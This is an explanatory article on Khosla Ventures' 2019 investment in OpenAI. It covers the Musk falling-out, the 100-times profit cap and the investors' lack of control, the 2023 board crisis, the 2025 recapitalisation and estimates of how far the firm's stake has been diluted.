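# Khosla Ventures' 2019 investment in OpenAI

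## How Khosla Ventures came to invest, and the reasons Khosla gives

In 2019 Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, invested about $50 million in OpenAI, the laboratory that released ChatGPT three years later, and became its first venture capital backer. OpenAI had started in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI Nonprofit, set up to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most tasks, and to make sure everyone benefited from it. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, but a charity relies on donations and cannot sell shares.

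Vinod Khosla set up Khosla Ventures in 2004, after co-founding the computer maker Sun Microsystems and later being a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. Institutions and wealthy people commit money to the firm's funds, and the firm chooses which companies to invest in. These fund investors take most of any profit but do not normally get a say in individual deals.

### Musk's money and the break of 2017

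Khosla's account of how he came to invest starts with Musk. He gave his fullest version in March 2026, in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), an interview with the magazine's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell. Khosla said Musk had committed a billion dollars and then "reneged because he wanted to be in control". By his account, Musk was holding Altman, Brockman and the others "hostage", so Altman had to look for money elsewhere, and "there was no other source". Khosla told Shontell to take this account with a grain of salt, and said he "wasn't privy to the battles" at OpenAI before he invested. He also has a large financial interest in OpenAI.

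Khosla's account of the money is roughly right, though he remembers a firm promise of $1 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said at its launch that Musk had committed to give as much as $1 billion eventually. Musk testified in April 2026 that "in strict monetary terms" he had given $38 million, though in a 2023 post on X he had put the figure at $100 million. He also testified that he had contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

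It is less clear why Musk stopped. OpenAI (2024) published a timeline with emails and text messages while Musk was suing it, so it had a stake in which messages it chose, but the messages themselves were written at the time. In July 2017 Sutskever, then OpenAI's research chief, wrote to Musk that the lab should go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI might eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware. That summer everyone, including Musk, agreed that the next step was some kind of for-profit company.

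They fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the equity and the job of chief executive. He proposed to appoint four directors himself, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that this would give him control at first, "but this will change quickly". On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever emailed him that the plan offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they had firmly committed to stay.

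Khosla's word "hostage" fits that email only in part. Musk was certainly using his money as leverage, but his written condition was that the others stay and keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In a second message the same minute, he withdrew the plan that would have given him control. Bloomberg reported from the trial that, by Musk's account, his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and wanted as much of a for-profit as possible for themselves. Brockman's private notes partly support that account. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'He wanted to be CEO'*, quotes an entry Brockman wrote after a November 2017 meeting at which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In it, Brockman conceded that Musk would be right to say "we weren't honest with him", because the others still wanted a for-profit, but without Musk.

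After the talks collapsed, Musk suggested making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. The staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

No court has decided who was right. Musk's suit, filed in 2024, went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, by which time he had dropped all of his 26 claims except unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. On May 18 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the case, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so they did not rule on the events of 2017. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and no ruling had been reported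 as of early December 2026. Altman testified about Musk, "I felt like he had abandoned us, not come through on his promises." This matches Khosla's version, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Khosla backed Altman.

### From Altman's call to OpenAI LP

More than a year passed between Musk's exit and the announcement of the deal, but OpenAI still had money during that time. On February 20, 2018, the day Musk said goodbye to the staff, OpenAI (2018) announced new donors and said that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was significantly increasing his contribution. Three weeks earlier, Brockman had written to Musk that the people they were talking to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments". In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, "even with aggressive growth".

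These emails cast doubt on Khosla's claim that "there was no other source". OpenAI lacked a way to raise as much money as it thought AGI would require. That December, Musk advised that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Khosla may have meant that no other venture firm was willing to invest, which would be a narrower and more plausible claim.

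Sam Altman telephoned Khosla at some point in 2018. Khosla told the story in *Predicting the Future with Vinod Khosla* (Khosla and Altman, 2025), an episode of the Uncapped podcast, which is hosted by Sam's brother Jack. According to a news report reposted by the trading platform Webull, Khosla said the call came when Musk "backed off funding OpenAI".

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money while the board of OpenAI Nonprofit kept control. Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment. OpenAI said the investors included Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures, "among others", but did not give the amounts invested or a valuation.

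Those figures came out years later, from Khosla's side. Khosla gave the $50 million figure on a conference stage in December 2023 and said the deal had been "almost impossible to diligence" because OpenAI's governance was so unusual (Fortune, 2023). (Diligence is the checking of a company's books, contracts and prospects before investing.) In the 2026 interview, he confirmed the $1 billion valuation when Shontell put the number to him. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, reports the stake as 5% of the company. That is $50 million divided by $1 billion, which is correct if the valuation included the new money. If $1 billion was OpenAI's value before the round, Khosla Ventures got at most about 4.8%, and less once the other investors' money is counted. Neither side has published the terms.

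Khosla has said several times that this was the largest initial investment of his 40-year career "by a factor of two", which would put the previous record at around $25 million. His claim doesn't cover later rounds, when venture firms often put much more into a company that is doing well. By his own account, his most famous investment, in the network equipment maker Juniper in the 1990s, was $3 million.

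Khosla Ventures invested in OpenAI in 2019 and probably committed the money in 2018, although no public document gives the date of the commitment. The firm's portfolio page, Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI*, lists "Invested 2019", while the report on the Uncapped episode dates the decision to 2018. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Khosla in spring 2025 for Masters of Scale's *Investing in the age of AI, part 1*, said she believed he had committed the money in 2018 and invested it in 2019, which fits both dates. Khosla did not correct her, and himself spoke of "2018 or early 2019".

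Khosla Ventures bought an interest in OpenAI LP. Khosla tends to say that he invested in a nonprofit, and interviewers and reporters have repeated it, but this is not literally true, since OpenAI Nonprofit had no ownership to sell. The mistake is understandable because when Altman called, the nonprofit was the only OpenAI the public knew, and its board also controlled the new partnership.

### The letter to fund investors

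Before or around the time the firm sent OpenAI the money, Khosla wrote to his fund investors to apologise. He says it is the only such letter he has sent in the firm's 20 years. The firm does not appear to have published the letter, so its contents are known only from his accounts, which differ in wording.

In December 2024, Khosla told James Joaquin, a fellow venture investor, that the letter had called the investment high risk and large, and had said it "makes no sense, but we're going to make it anyway" (Joaquin, 2024, *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*). In the Masters of Scale interview a few months later, he added that the letter had described OpenAI as a nonprofit with no product, business or revenue plan. In March 2026 he told Fortune he had written that he realised "how foolhardy this looks". These are all paraphrases from memory, and none should be quoted as the letter's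 text.

In every telling, however, Khosla says he told the fund's investors that the deal looked unreasonable and that he was making it anyway. In the first two, he stressed that he had not asked their permission. He did not need it, since they pay the firm to choose investments. The advance apology makes most sense as a way to stay on good terms with people whose money he would want for the next fund. If the letter reads as he remembers it, it is the best evidence that he saw the risk at the time and did not add it to the story later. The fund's investors presumably have copies, and any of them could confirm what it says.

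### Khosla's reasons, and when he gave them

Khosla has given three main reasons for going ahead. The record shows him giving them only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the investment already looked brilliant, so each is worth checking against evidence from before that date.

Khosla's longest-standing reason was that he expected a sharp upturn in what AI could do. He told Joaquin that he was convinced of "an inflection point in AI capability" but had no idea when it would come. If the technology then made a profit, he figured, "somehow we'd make a return". On Masters of Scale, he explained his reasoning with the example of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. In 1996 he looked at its growth and decided that it had left the flat part of an exponential curve. Every large telephone company he spoke to said it would never use TCP/IP in its public network.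 He backed Juniper to build the equipment anyway, and by his account $3 million became $7.5 billion. He watched the trend in AI too, and by the time he talked to Altman in 2018, the progress had convinced him that breakthroughs were coming. He said that whether they took three years or ten "didn't matter if the effect was large enough".

This argument supports betting on AI, but not on OpenAI in particular. In 2018 it would have justified buying shares in Google at least as well. The analogy also flatters Khosla, since investors who extrapolate a curve and are wrong seldom talk about it in interviews. But his belief in AI predates the deal by years. He points to two articles he wrote for the technology site TechCrunch in 2012, in which he asked whether AI might do the work of doctors and teachers.

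Khosla says OpenAI stood out because of its people. On Uncapped in July 2025, he said his reaction to Altman's call was "We have the right team". That same year he told el Kaliouby that a startup's plan will change and that the team determines what it changes into. This view is at least consistent with investing $50 million in a company that, as he recalls telling his fund investors, had no plan. In March 2026 he put more weight on character, telling Fortune that Altman had "great values" and, as far as Khosla knew, had never taken equity in OpenAI. No statement from 2018 or 2019 about the team has come to light, though one would not prove much, since venture investors praise the founders of nearly everything they fund.

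The third reason is China. Khosla told Fortune in March 2026 that Google had good AI, and that the Chinese search company Baidu had opened an office down the road from Google in Silicon Valley and was "stealing all their best people by overpaying them". He thought there "needed to be another AI effort in the West". Lichtenberg concludes from this that Khosla's reasoning was "less financial than geopolitical".

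The evidence does not establish that worry about China moved Khosla to invest. His statement that it did comes seven years after the investment. In the 2024 conversation he called himself "a huge China hawk" in answer to a question about national security. When asked in the same conversation why he had invested in OpenAI, he talked about the inflection point and the return. Asked again in 2025, he talked about exponential curves. The motive is plausible for the period, because the worry was already circulating among OpenAI's founders and Khosla may have shared it. In July 2017 Musk had forwarded to Brockman and Sutskever an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

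The closest thing to a contemporary record is *A Glimpse into the Future* (Khosla and Altman, 2019), a conversation between Khosla and Sam Altman at a Khosla Ventures event. The firm posted it on May 21, 2019, ten weeks after the announcement. The firm's short description covers OpenAI's ambition to build an intelligence more capable than humans, the difference between AI and AGI, and what AGI might accomplish. This fits the first reason well enough, but the description does not mention China or why the firm had invested.

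### What "first" means

Fortune called Khosla OpenAI's "very first VC investor" in 2023, and the description is still used. Musk, Hoffman and other donors had been giving OpenAI money for years before Khosla invested, but donors get no financial return. Hoffman's foundation also invested in the round, as did others whom OpenAI did not name. Microsoft was not among them, as Fortune (2019) reported that July when Microsoft announced its own deal with OpenAI.

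The claim is that Khosla Ventures was the first venture capital firm to invest in OpenAI, as part of its first group of investors. The investment by Hoffman's foundation is consistent with that, because a charitable foundation is not a venture firm. But it contradicts the looser phrase "first institutional investor", which Shontell used in 2026, or at least means the two tied for first. El Kaliouby mentioned in 2025 that Altman had a stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, but did not say when Y Combinator bought the stake. If Y Combinator bought it before Khosla Ventures invested, even the narrower claim would need a qualification.

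## What the $50 million bought: a capped return and no control

Khosla Ventures invested $50 million to become a limited partner in OpenAI LP. It got a claim on the partnership's future profits, up to a cap, and almost no say in how OpenAI operated. OpenAI Nonprofit, the general partner, ran the partnership through its board. The other limited partners were investors and OpenAI employees. Employees received interests in the partnership instead of the shares a startup would normally offer.

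The partnership did include OpenAI's laboratory. OpenAI moved its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, according to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which let Musk's case against OpenAI go to trial. But the partnership had no way of making money yet. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would work on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to figure out how to create a return only once it had built safe AGI.

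### Different caps for different investors

OpenAI negotiated a profit cap with each limited partner separately. It capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and expected to offer lower multiples later. Any profit above the caps would go to OpenAI Nonprofit. Khosla Ventures' own contract is not public, but nothing suggests its terms differed from those OpenAI announced for the round.

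Microsoft, which invested four months later, got a much lower multiple. Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that OpenAI would not disclose the multiple at the time. The Microsoft figures below come from the 2026 court order.

| Investment | Sum invested | Most the investor could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures, 2019 | $50 million | $5 billion | 100 |
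| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising from 2025 | 6 at first |

Microsoft's three caps add up to $92 billion. Fortune (2023) found the same total in documents about the 2023 deal, so these numbers are fairly reliable.

### What it would take to reach $5 billion

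How much OpenAI would have to pay out before the cap affected Khosla Ventures depends on the firm's share. In a simplified model, the firm receives the smaller of two amounts:

payout = min(share × total payouts, 100 × sum invested)

With a 5% share, the firm reaches its $5 billion cap when OpenAI has paid out $100 billion in total, and it gets nothing more after that. If OpenAI issues new interests to others and dilutes the firm's share to 2.5%, the cap stays at $5 billion, but total payouts have to reach $200 billion before the firm reaches it. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, an undiluted 5% share would bring in $50 billion without a cap and $5 billion with one.

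OpenAI's total payouts are the cash it distributes over its whole life, while its valuation is what investors think the company is worth today. A $100 billion valuation would not have meant that Khosla Ventures had collected $5 billion, or even that its stake was worth that much. Suppose OpenAI has an even chance of paying out $200 billion or nothing, for an average of $100 billion. Without a cap, a 5% share brings in $10 billion half the time, or $5 billion on average. With the cap, it brings in $5 billion half the time, so the stake is worth half as much, $2.5 billion on average, even though average payouts only just reach the threshold.

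The real order of payments was also more complicated than the model. According to the documents Fortune saw in January 2023, "first close partners" would get their original investment back first. Then 75% of OpenAI's profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its investment, which would total $13 billion. Fortune could not tell whether "first close partners" meant Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation or some later group.

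If the term did cover Khosla Ventures, the firm would have been among the first to recover its $50 million but well behind Microsoft in receiving any profit. Microsoft would need about $17.3 billion of profits to recover $13 billion at that rate, leaving about $4.3 billion for everyone else. The simple model would therefore overstate what the firm received if OpenAI made only modest profits. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) still described Microsoft as first in line. OpenAI was not close to making any of these payments when the documents were drawn up, since it was projecting a loss of more than $508 million for 2022.

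### The purple box

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI LP's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, the lab's statement of principles on AGI, came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI also said it might merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a race to AGI, even if investors got nothing.

The investor paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by Field, describes an early version from a term sheet that Altman emailed to Musk in August 2018. OpenAI told investors that they could lose all their money, and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It reserved the right to put all its cash back into research. It also said that the directors' duties "flow exclusively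 to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", so investors who thought the board was ruining the company would have had trouble arguing that the board owed them anything.

Altman described the deal to Musk in similar terms in March 2019, writing that OpenAI had raised its first round, "led by Reid and Vinod", and that all the investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". Khosla has since said that he did hope for a return, so Altman's statement seems to describe what OpenAI owed its investors rather than what they wanted.

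OpenAI kept the warning after ChatGPT made the company famous. A similar notice appears at the front of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a holding company in OpenAI's later structure. Under that agreement, members also needed the holding company's consent to transfer their interests. If Khosla Ventures held its stake through Aestas by then, it could not sell without that consent, even if it disagreed with the board.

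### Who could vote

Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying investors and employees. In March 2019 Khosla Ventures had no seat on the board, whose eight members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and five people from outside the company. Hoffman was one of the five, although his foundation had invested in the round.

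Certain "Major Decisions" needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. But votes were weighted by contribution, and Microsoft's $1 billion gave it 85% of the total. That implies contributions of about $1.18 billion, of which Khosla Ventures' $50 million was a little over 4%. Microsoft could therefore approve or block a major decision by itself, however Khosla Ventures voted.

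### Was 100 times too high to matter?

Critics attacked the cap as soon as OpenAI announced it. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would hit the limit only after making $1 billion, and said some people thought the returns were "limited" in name only. It argued that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals. Microsoft's cap was a lower multiple, but in July 2019 its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

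OpenAI replied that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. By GeekWire's figures, everyone other than Microsoft had invested roughly $180 million by mid-2019. With returns capped at 100 times, OpenAI would owe them at most about $18 billion, and two orders of magnitude more would be about $1.8 trillion. That expectation was reasonable if you believed OpenAI might build AGI, and absurd otherwise. If OpenAI became a very successful software company instead, returns might never reach the cap, and the nonprofit would get nothing from it.

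The cap of 100 times was easier to justify than OpenAI's critics allowed, though. Suppose an investor in 2019 thought OpenAI had a one in twenty chance of reaching the cap and would otherwise return nothing. With a cap of 20 times, that investor would only break even on average. With a cap of 100 times, the average return would be five times the investment, and a venture firm might take that bet. Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times, but it also got an exclusive contract to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to commercialise its technology. Hood expected the larger gains to come from cloud revenue. Khosla Ventures had no comparable source of income from OpenAI, so Microsoft's terms don't prove that the firm would have accepted a lower cap.

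Khosla was also one of the few investors for whom a cap of 100 times was a real sacrifice. By his own figures, Juniper had returned 2,500 times the investment, and the same cap would have cut the $7.5 billion return to $300 million. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a blog post Irpan wrote the day after the announcement, was about right that an early investor might make 100 times the investment on a really good startup and more on an extraordinary one.

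The objection grew stronger as OpenAI raised more money. According to the 2026 court order, the partnership's total cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors had to receive that much before the nonprofit shared in what remained. The figure appears in the order's account of 2019, but it probably describes a later total, because Microsoft's $92 billion and the $150 billion that Fortune's documents allowed for venture firms buying employees' shares in 2023 add up to $242 billion. Two orders of magnitude above $250 billion would be $25 trillion, about the US GDP in 2022.

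The question came up again at the 2026 trial, when OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on his earlier testimony that OpenAI had kept its promises as long as it capped investors' profits. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is", and said that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was a for-profit. Musk had an obvious interest in saying so, but his point is sound, because a cap benefits a charity only if profits have a realistic chance of exceeding it.

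### The reported 20% rise

Irpan also wrote that critics worried OpenAI might later raise the cap from 100 times to 1,000 times. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 1,000 times after 13 increases.

This increase may not have applied to Khosla Ventures. The Economist said it applied to the 100-times cap, which would include the first round. The court order confirms it only for the $10 billion Microsoft invested in 2023, whose $60 billion cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. The order gives fixed amounts for Microsoft's two earlier investments and does not discuss the first round's cap. The Economist may have been right, or it may have mistakenly applied a term of Microsoft's 2023 deal to the better-known 100-times cap.

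The difference was small for Khosla Ventures. If its cap rose, it went from $5 billion to $6 billion in January 2025, and the recapitalisation that October removed the cap before a second increase was due.

### November 2023

The control terms mattered much more than the cap on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI Nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Directors Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley made the decision, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. The directors did not have to consult investors and did not do so. GeekWire's list of major decisions that needed the limited partners' approval does not include removing a chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested far more than anyone else, learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

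An investor who spoke anonymously to Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, said the investors had no warning. Mathews reported that OpenAI's venture backers, including Khosla Ventures, had no board seats and no control. She attributed this partly to their buying shares through tender offers, but that is wrong for Khosla Ventures' 2019 stake, because the firm invested directly in the partnership. Mathews also saw no sign of a "key man" clause in investment materials from earlier in 2023. Such a clause gives investors certain rights if a named person leaves. The 2019 agreement could have been different, but no one has reported that Khosla Ventures had such a clause or tried to use one.

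The firm could have lost its whole stake. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to hire them. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion. There is no sign that this included anything for outside investors, who would have been left with stakes in a company that had lost its staff. Mathews (2023) wrote in *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* that venture firms' shares could easily have become worthless. Khosla Ventures had originally invested only $50 million, but by then its stake was worth billions on paper at the price in a pending tender offer.

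Altman returned on November 21 with a new board. Microsoft had no seat either, but its executives discussed candidates with Altman by text message and objected to some of them. Microsoft had influence beyond its contract because OpenAI depended on its data centres and it was ready to hire OpenAI's staff. Khosla Ventures had no comparable influence, and although Khosla attacked the board in public, he could not overrule it.

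Ten days later The Information published a profile of Khosla in which he admitted a mistake. As Mathews relays it, his firm had invested without discussing or considering that the nonprofit's board, rather than Altman, was ultimately in charge. Khosla said he knew Altman well enough to assume that nothing of the kind would happen, but conceded that he "probably should have worried about it". On stage the same day, he said the deal had been almost impossible to check. The two remarks are compatible, since he could have noticed that the structure was odd without asking who had the power to fire Altman. OpenAI had made the answer public in its 2019 announcement, which included a provision from the investors' own paperwork that kept OpenAI Nonprofit in control.

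## Later purchases, the end of the cap and the value of the stake

Khosla Ventures bought more of OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year after OpenAI Nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. It raised $405 million to take part in a $6.6 billion funding round that valued the company at $157 billion. This purchase is the best documented of the firm's later dealings in OpenAI, and it gave the firm a far smaller share of the company than its $50 million investment in 2019 had.

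### The 2024 purchase

Khosla Ventures raised the money through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to pool money for one investment. Venture firms often do this when a startup they backed early needs more than their ordinary funds can supply. According to ChainCatcher's *Khosla Ventures raises over $400 million to invest in OpenAI's $6.6 billion* (2024), The Information broke the story, citing a regulatory document and unnamed sources, who said the money would come from both Khosla Ventures and outside investors. Neither the firm nor OpenAI has published the split, so it is unclear how much of the $405 million came from Khosla Ventures.

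At the round's valuation, the SPV could buy very little of OpenAI:

$405 million ÷ $157 billion ≈ 0.26%

Even that is an upper limit, because it assumes that none of the money went to fees. The price of 1% of OpenAI rose from about $10 million when Khosla Ventures invested in 2019 to $1.57 billion in 2024.

The American Bazaar wrote that the purchase raised the firm's stake to at least 6%, which can't be right. Even if the firm had kept its full 5% since 2019, another 0.26% would have raised its stake to only 5.26%. Its stake had already fallen below 5% because OpenAI had brought in Microsoft and other investors.

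### Other purchases and sales

Venture firms also bought OpenAI shares from employees in 2021 and 2023, but it is not clear that Khosla Ventures was one of them. Mathews's remark about venture backers buying through tender offers (organised sales of existing shares) would include Khosla Ventures if read literally, but it is weak evidence that the firm bought shares because it refers to the backers as a group.

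It is also unclear whether Khosla Ventures took part in OpenAI's 2026 rounds, as no purchase is confirmed. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, all of it from SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon, and said that more financial investors would probably join. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) says that the round reached $122 billion in March, with about two dozen other participants. It also covers the money that OpenAI raised in November 2026, but its sources did not name the backers.

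No sale by Khosla Ventures is documented either, but it may have sold some of its stake, because investors in a private company can usually sell without telling the public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define the firm* that Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm that invested in OpenAI after Khosla Ventures, was selling part of its stake in August 2026. One Thrive fund had grown to about $3.7 billion, thanks to OpenAI and the rocket company SpaceX. Thrive's sale shows that an OpenAI investor can find buyers before the company lists on a stock exchange, but not whether Khosla Ventures has looked for any.

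A little evidence suggests that Khosla Ventures has not sold much of its stake. In July 2026, when the firm was raising new funds, The Next Web's *Khosla Ventures, first backer of OpenAI, is raising up to $5.5bn* (2026) described early AI investors' gains as gains on paper.

### How capped interests became shares

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, replacing the old claims on the company with new ones. OpenAI LP's successor became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company issues ordinary shares, but its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI Nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control.

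Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Employees and the other investors together received about 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Khosla Ventures' shares are part of that 47%. The Foundation received the remaining 26% or so, worth about $130 billion.

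The change replaced Khosla Ventures' capped share of profits with shares whose returns are uncapped. While the plan still needed approval, The Information reported that Khosla Ventures and Microsoft, early backers whose returns OpenAI had capped, would get conventional equity with "a theoretically limitless upside". After the deal closed, Transformer confirmed that the caps were gone for all shareholders.

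The number of shares that first-round investors received is not public, and the value of Khosla Ventures' stake depends on it. OpenAI could have converted each investor's percentage as though the cap had never existed, which would have given the first-round investors everything above the cap for free. Or it could have given Khosla Ventures shares worth exactly its $5 billion cap, which would have been 1% of the company at a $500 billion valuation. The actual terms could lie between the two, or could have given the firm less than 1%, since OpenAI was far from paying any investor $5 billion.

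### What the nonprofit gave up

The Foundation exchanged its right to all profits above the caps for about a quarter of the company. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. The 2026 court order put the investors' combined caps at more than $250 billion. Taking that figure as fixed, a simple comparison is:

old terms: nonprofit receives whatever exceeds $250 billion

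new terms: nonprofit receives 26% of everything

| OpenAI's total payouts | Nonprofit, old terms | Nonprofit, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if total payouts stay below about $338 billion, and worse above that. This comparison leaves out the 20% annual rise due on some of Microsoft's cap, which would have made the old terms less generous to the nonprofit. It also leaves out the dilution of the Foundation's 26% by new investors, and the Foundation's warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, points out that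 OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The warrant could narrow the gap in the bottom rows of the table, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

OpenAI argued that the recapitalisation would help its nonprofit. Before the deal closed, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit was starting a $50 million grant programme and that recapitalisation "would unlock the ability to do much more". When it closed, Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is a real advantage, because under the old terms the nonprofit might have waited decades for its share of the profits, and it can sell shares much sooner.

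OpenAI also said it needed the change to raise money. In May 2025 its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed out of recent rounds because of the company's structure. Half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring and on lifting the cap. If OpenAI could not have paid for its computers without that money, the nonprofit would have kept a larger claim, but the company would have been much smaller.

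Not for Private Gain, a coalition that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, objected that it would remove legal safeguards for OpenAI's mission. Directors would no longer have to put the mission ahead of profit, only balance the two. When OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, the coalition concluded that five of the six safeguards it had listed in the old structure were still at risk and that the sixth, the caps on profit, would disappear.

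The caps were worth something, as critics argue. SoftBank would hardly have made billions of dollars depend on lifting them if it thought profits would never get that high. But OpenAI is right that a charity can't spend a claim on profits that may never exist. The change benefits the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a very large but ordinary company, and hurts it most if AGI produces more wealth than any company ever has, which is the case the cap was designed for.

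OpenAI's argument about raising money is weakest for first-round investors such as Khosla Ventures, which had agreed to the cap in 2019 and had long since handed over their money. OpenAI could in principle have offered uncapped shares to new investors and kept the cap for the old ones. A single class of claims is simpler to list on a stock exchange, and investors with contracts can resist changes that hurt them, but neither point explains why early backers should have received returns above 100 times their investment without giving anything in exchange. Whether they did depends on the conversion terms, which have not been disclosed.

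### How much of the 5% is left

Most published estimates of the stake start from 5%, but Khosla Ventures' percentage falls each time OpenAI issues shares to someone else. Public figures allow a rough estimate of its current stake.

By October 2025 Microsoft had 27% of the company. Investors in the October 2024 round had paid $6.6 billion for about 4%, at a valuation of $157 billion. Those in the $40 billion round that SoftBank led in 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, got about 13%. Together these newer investors had roughly 44%, leaving 56% for everyone else, including the Foundation, the employees and the first-round investors. If Khosla Ventures' 5% shrank in the same proportion, it became 2.8%.

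OpenAI then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, selling about 14% of the company. That would reduce Khosla Ventures' stake from 2.8% to 2.4%. The $11 billion raised in November 2026 was for less than 1% of the company and barely changes this estimate.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that the firm has kept half of its original percentage, though this may be slightly high because the calculation leaves out shares that OpenAI has issued to employees since 2019. The calculation also assumes that the firm started with a full 5% and sold nothing, and that the cap did not reduce its stake in the conversion. If OpenAI converted the firm's interest into only 1% in 2025, the later rounds would have cut that to about 0.85%.

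In April 2026 the investor Sheel Mohnot posted on X a reconstructed spreadsheet of OpenAI's shareholders that may not account correctly for dilution. According to Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft's 17x Gain, SoftBank's Big Position*, it listed Microsoft's stake after the March round as 26.79%, worth $228.3 billion, on roughly $13 billion invested. But if Microsoft had 27% before OpenAI sold 14% to others, it should have had about 23% afterwards, unless it bought many more shares or OpenAI had yet to issue most of the new ones. Whoever built the spreadsheet may have multiplied an old percentage by a new valuation.

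### What the stake is worth

*The $15 Billion Question* (2025) makes that mistake with Khosla Ventures. It multiplies 5% by OpenAI's March 2025 valuation of $300 billion to get $15 billion, "a 300x return in six years". The arithmetic is correct, but the firm's stake was probably not worth $15 billion at any point when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. The cap still applied in March 2025 and limited the firm's total return to about $5 billion. A buyer who expected OpenAI to remove the cap might have paid more than that for the stake.

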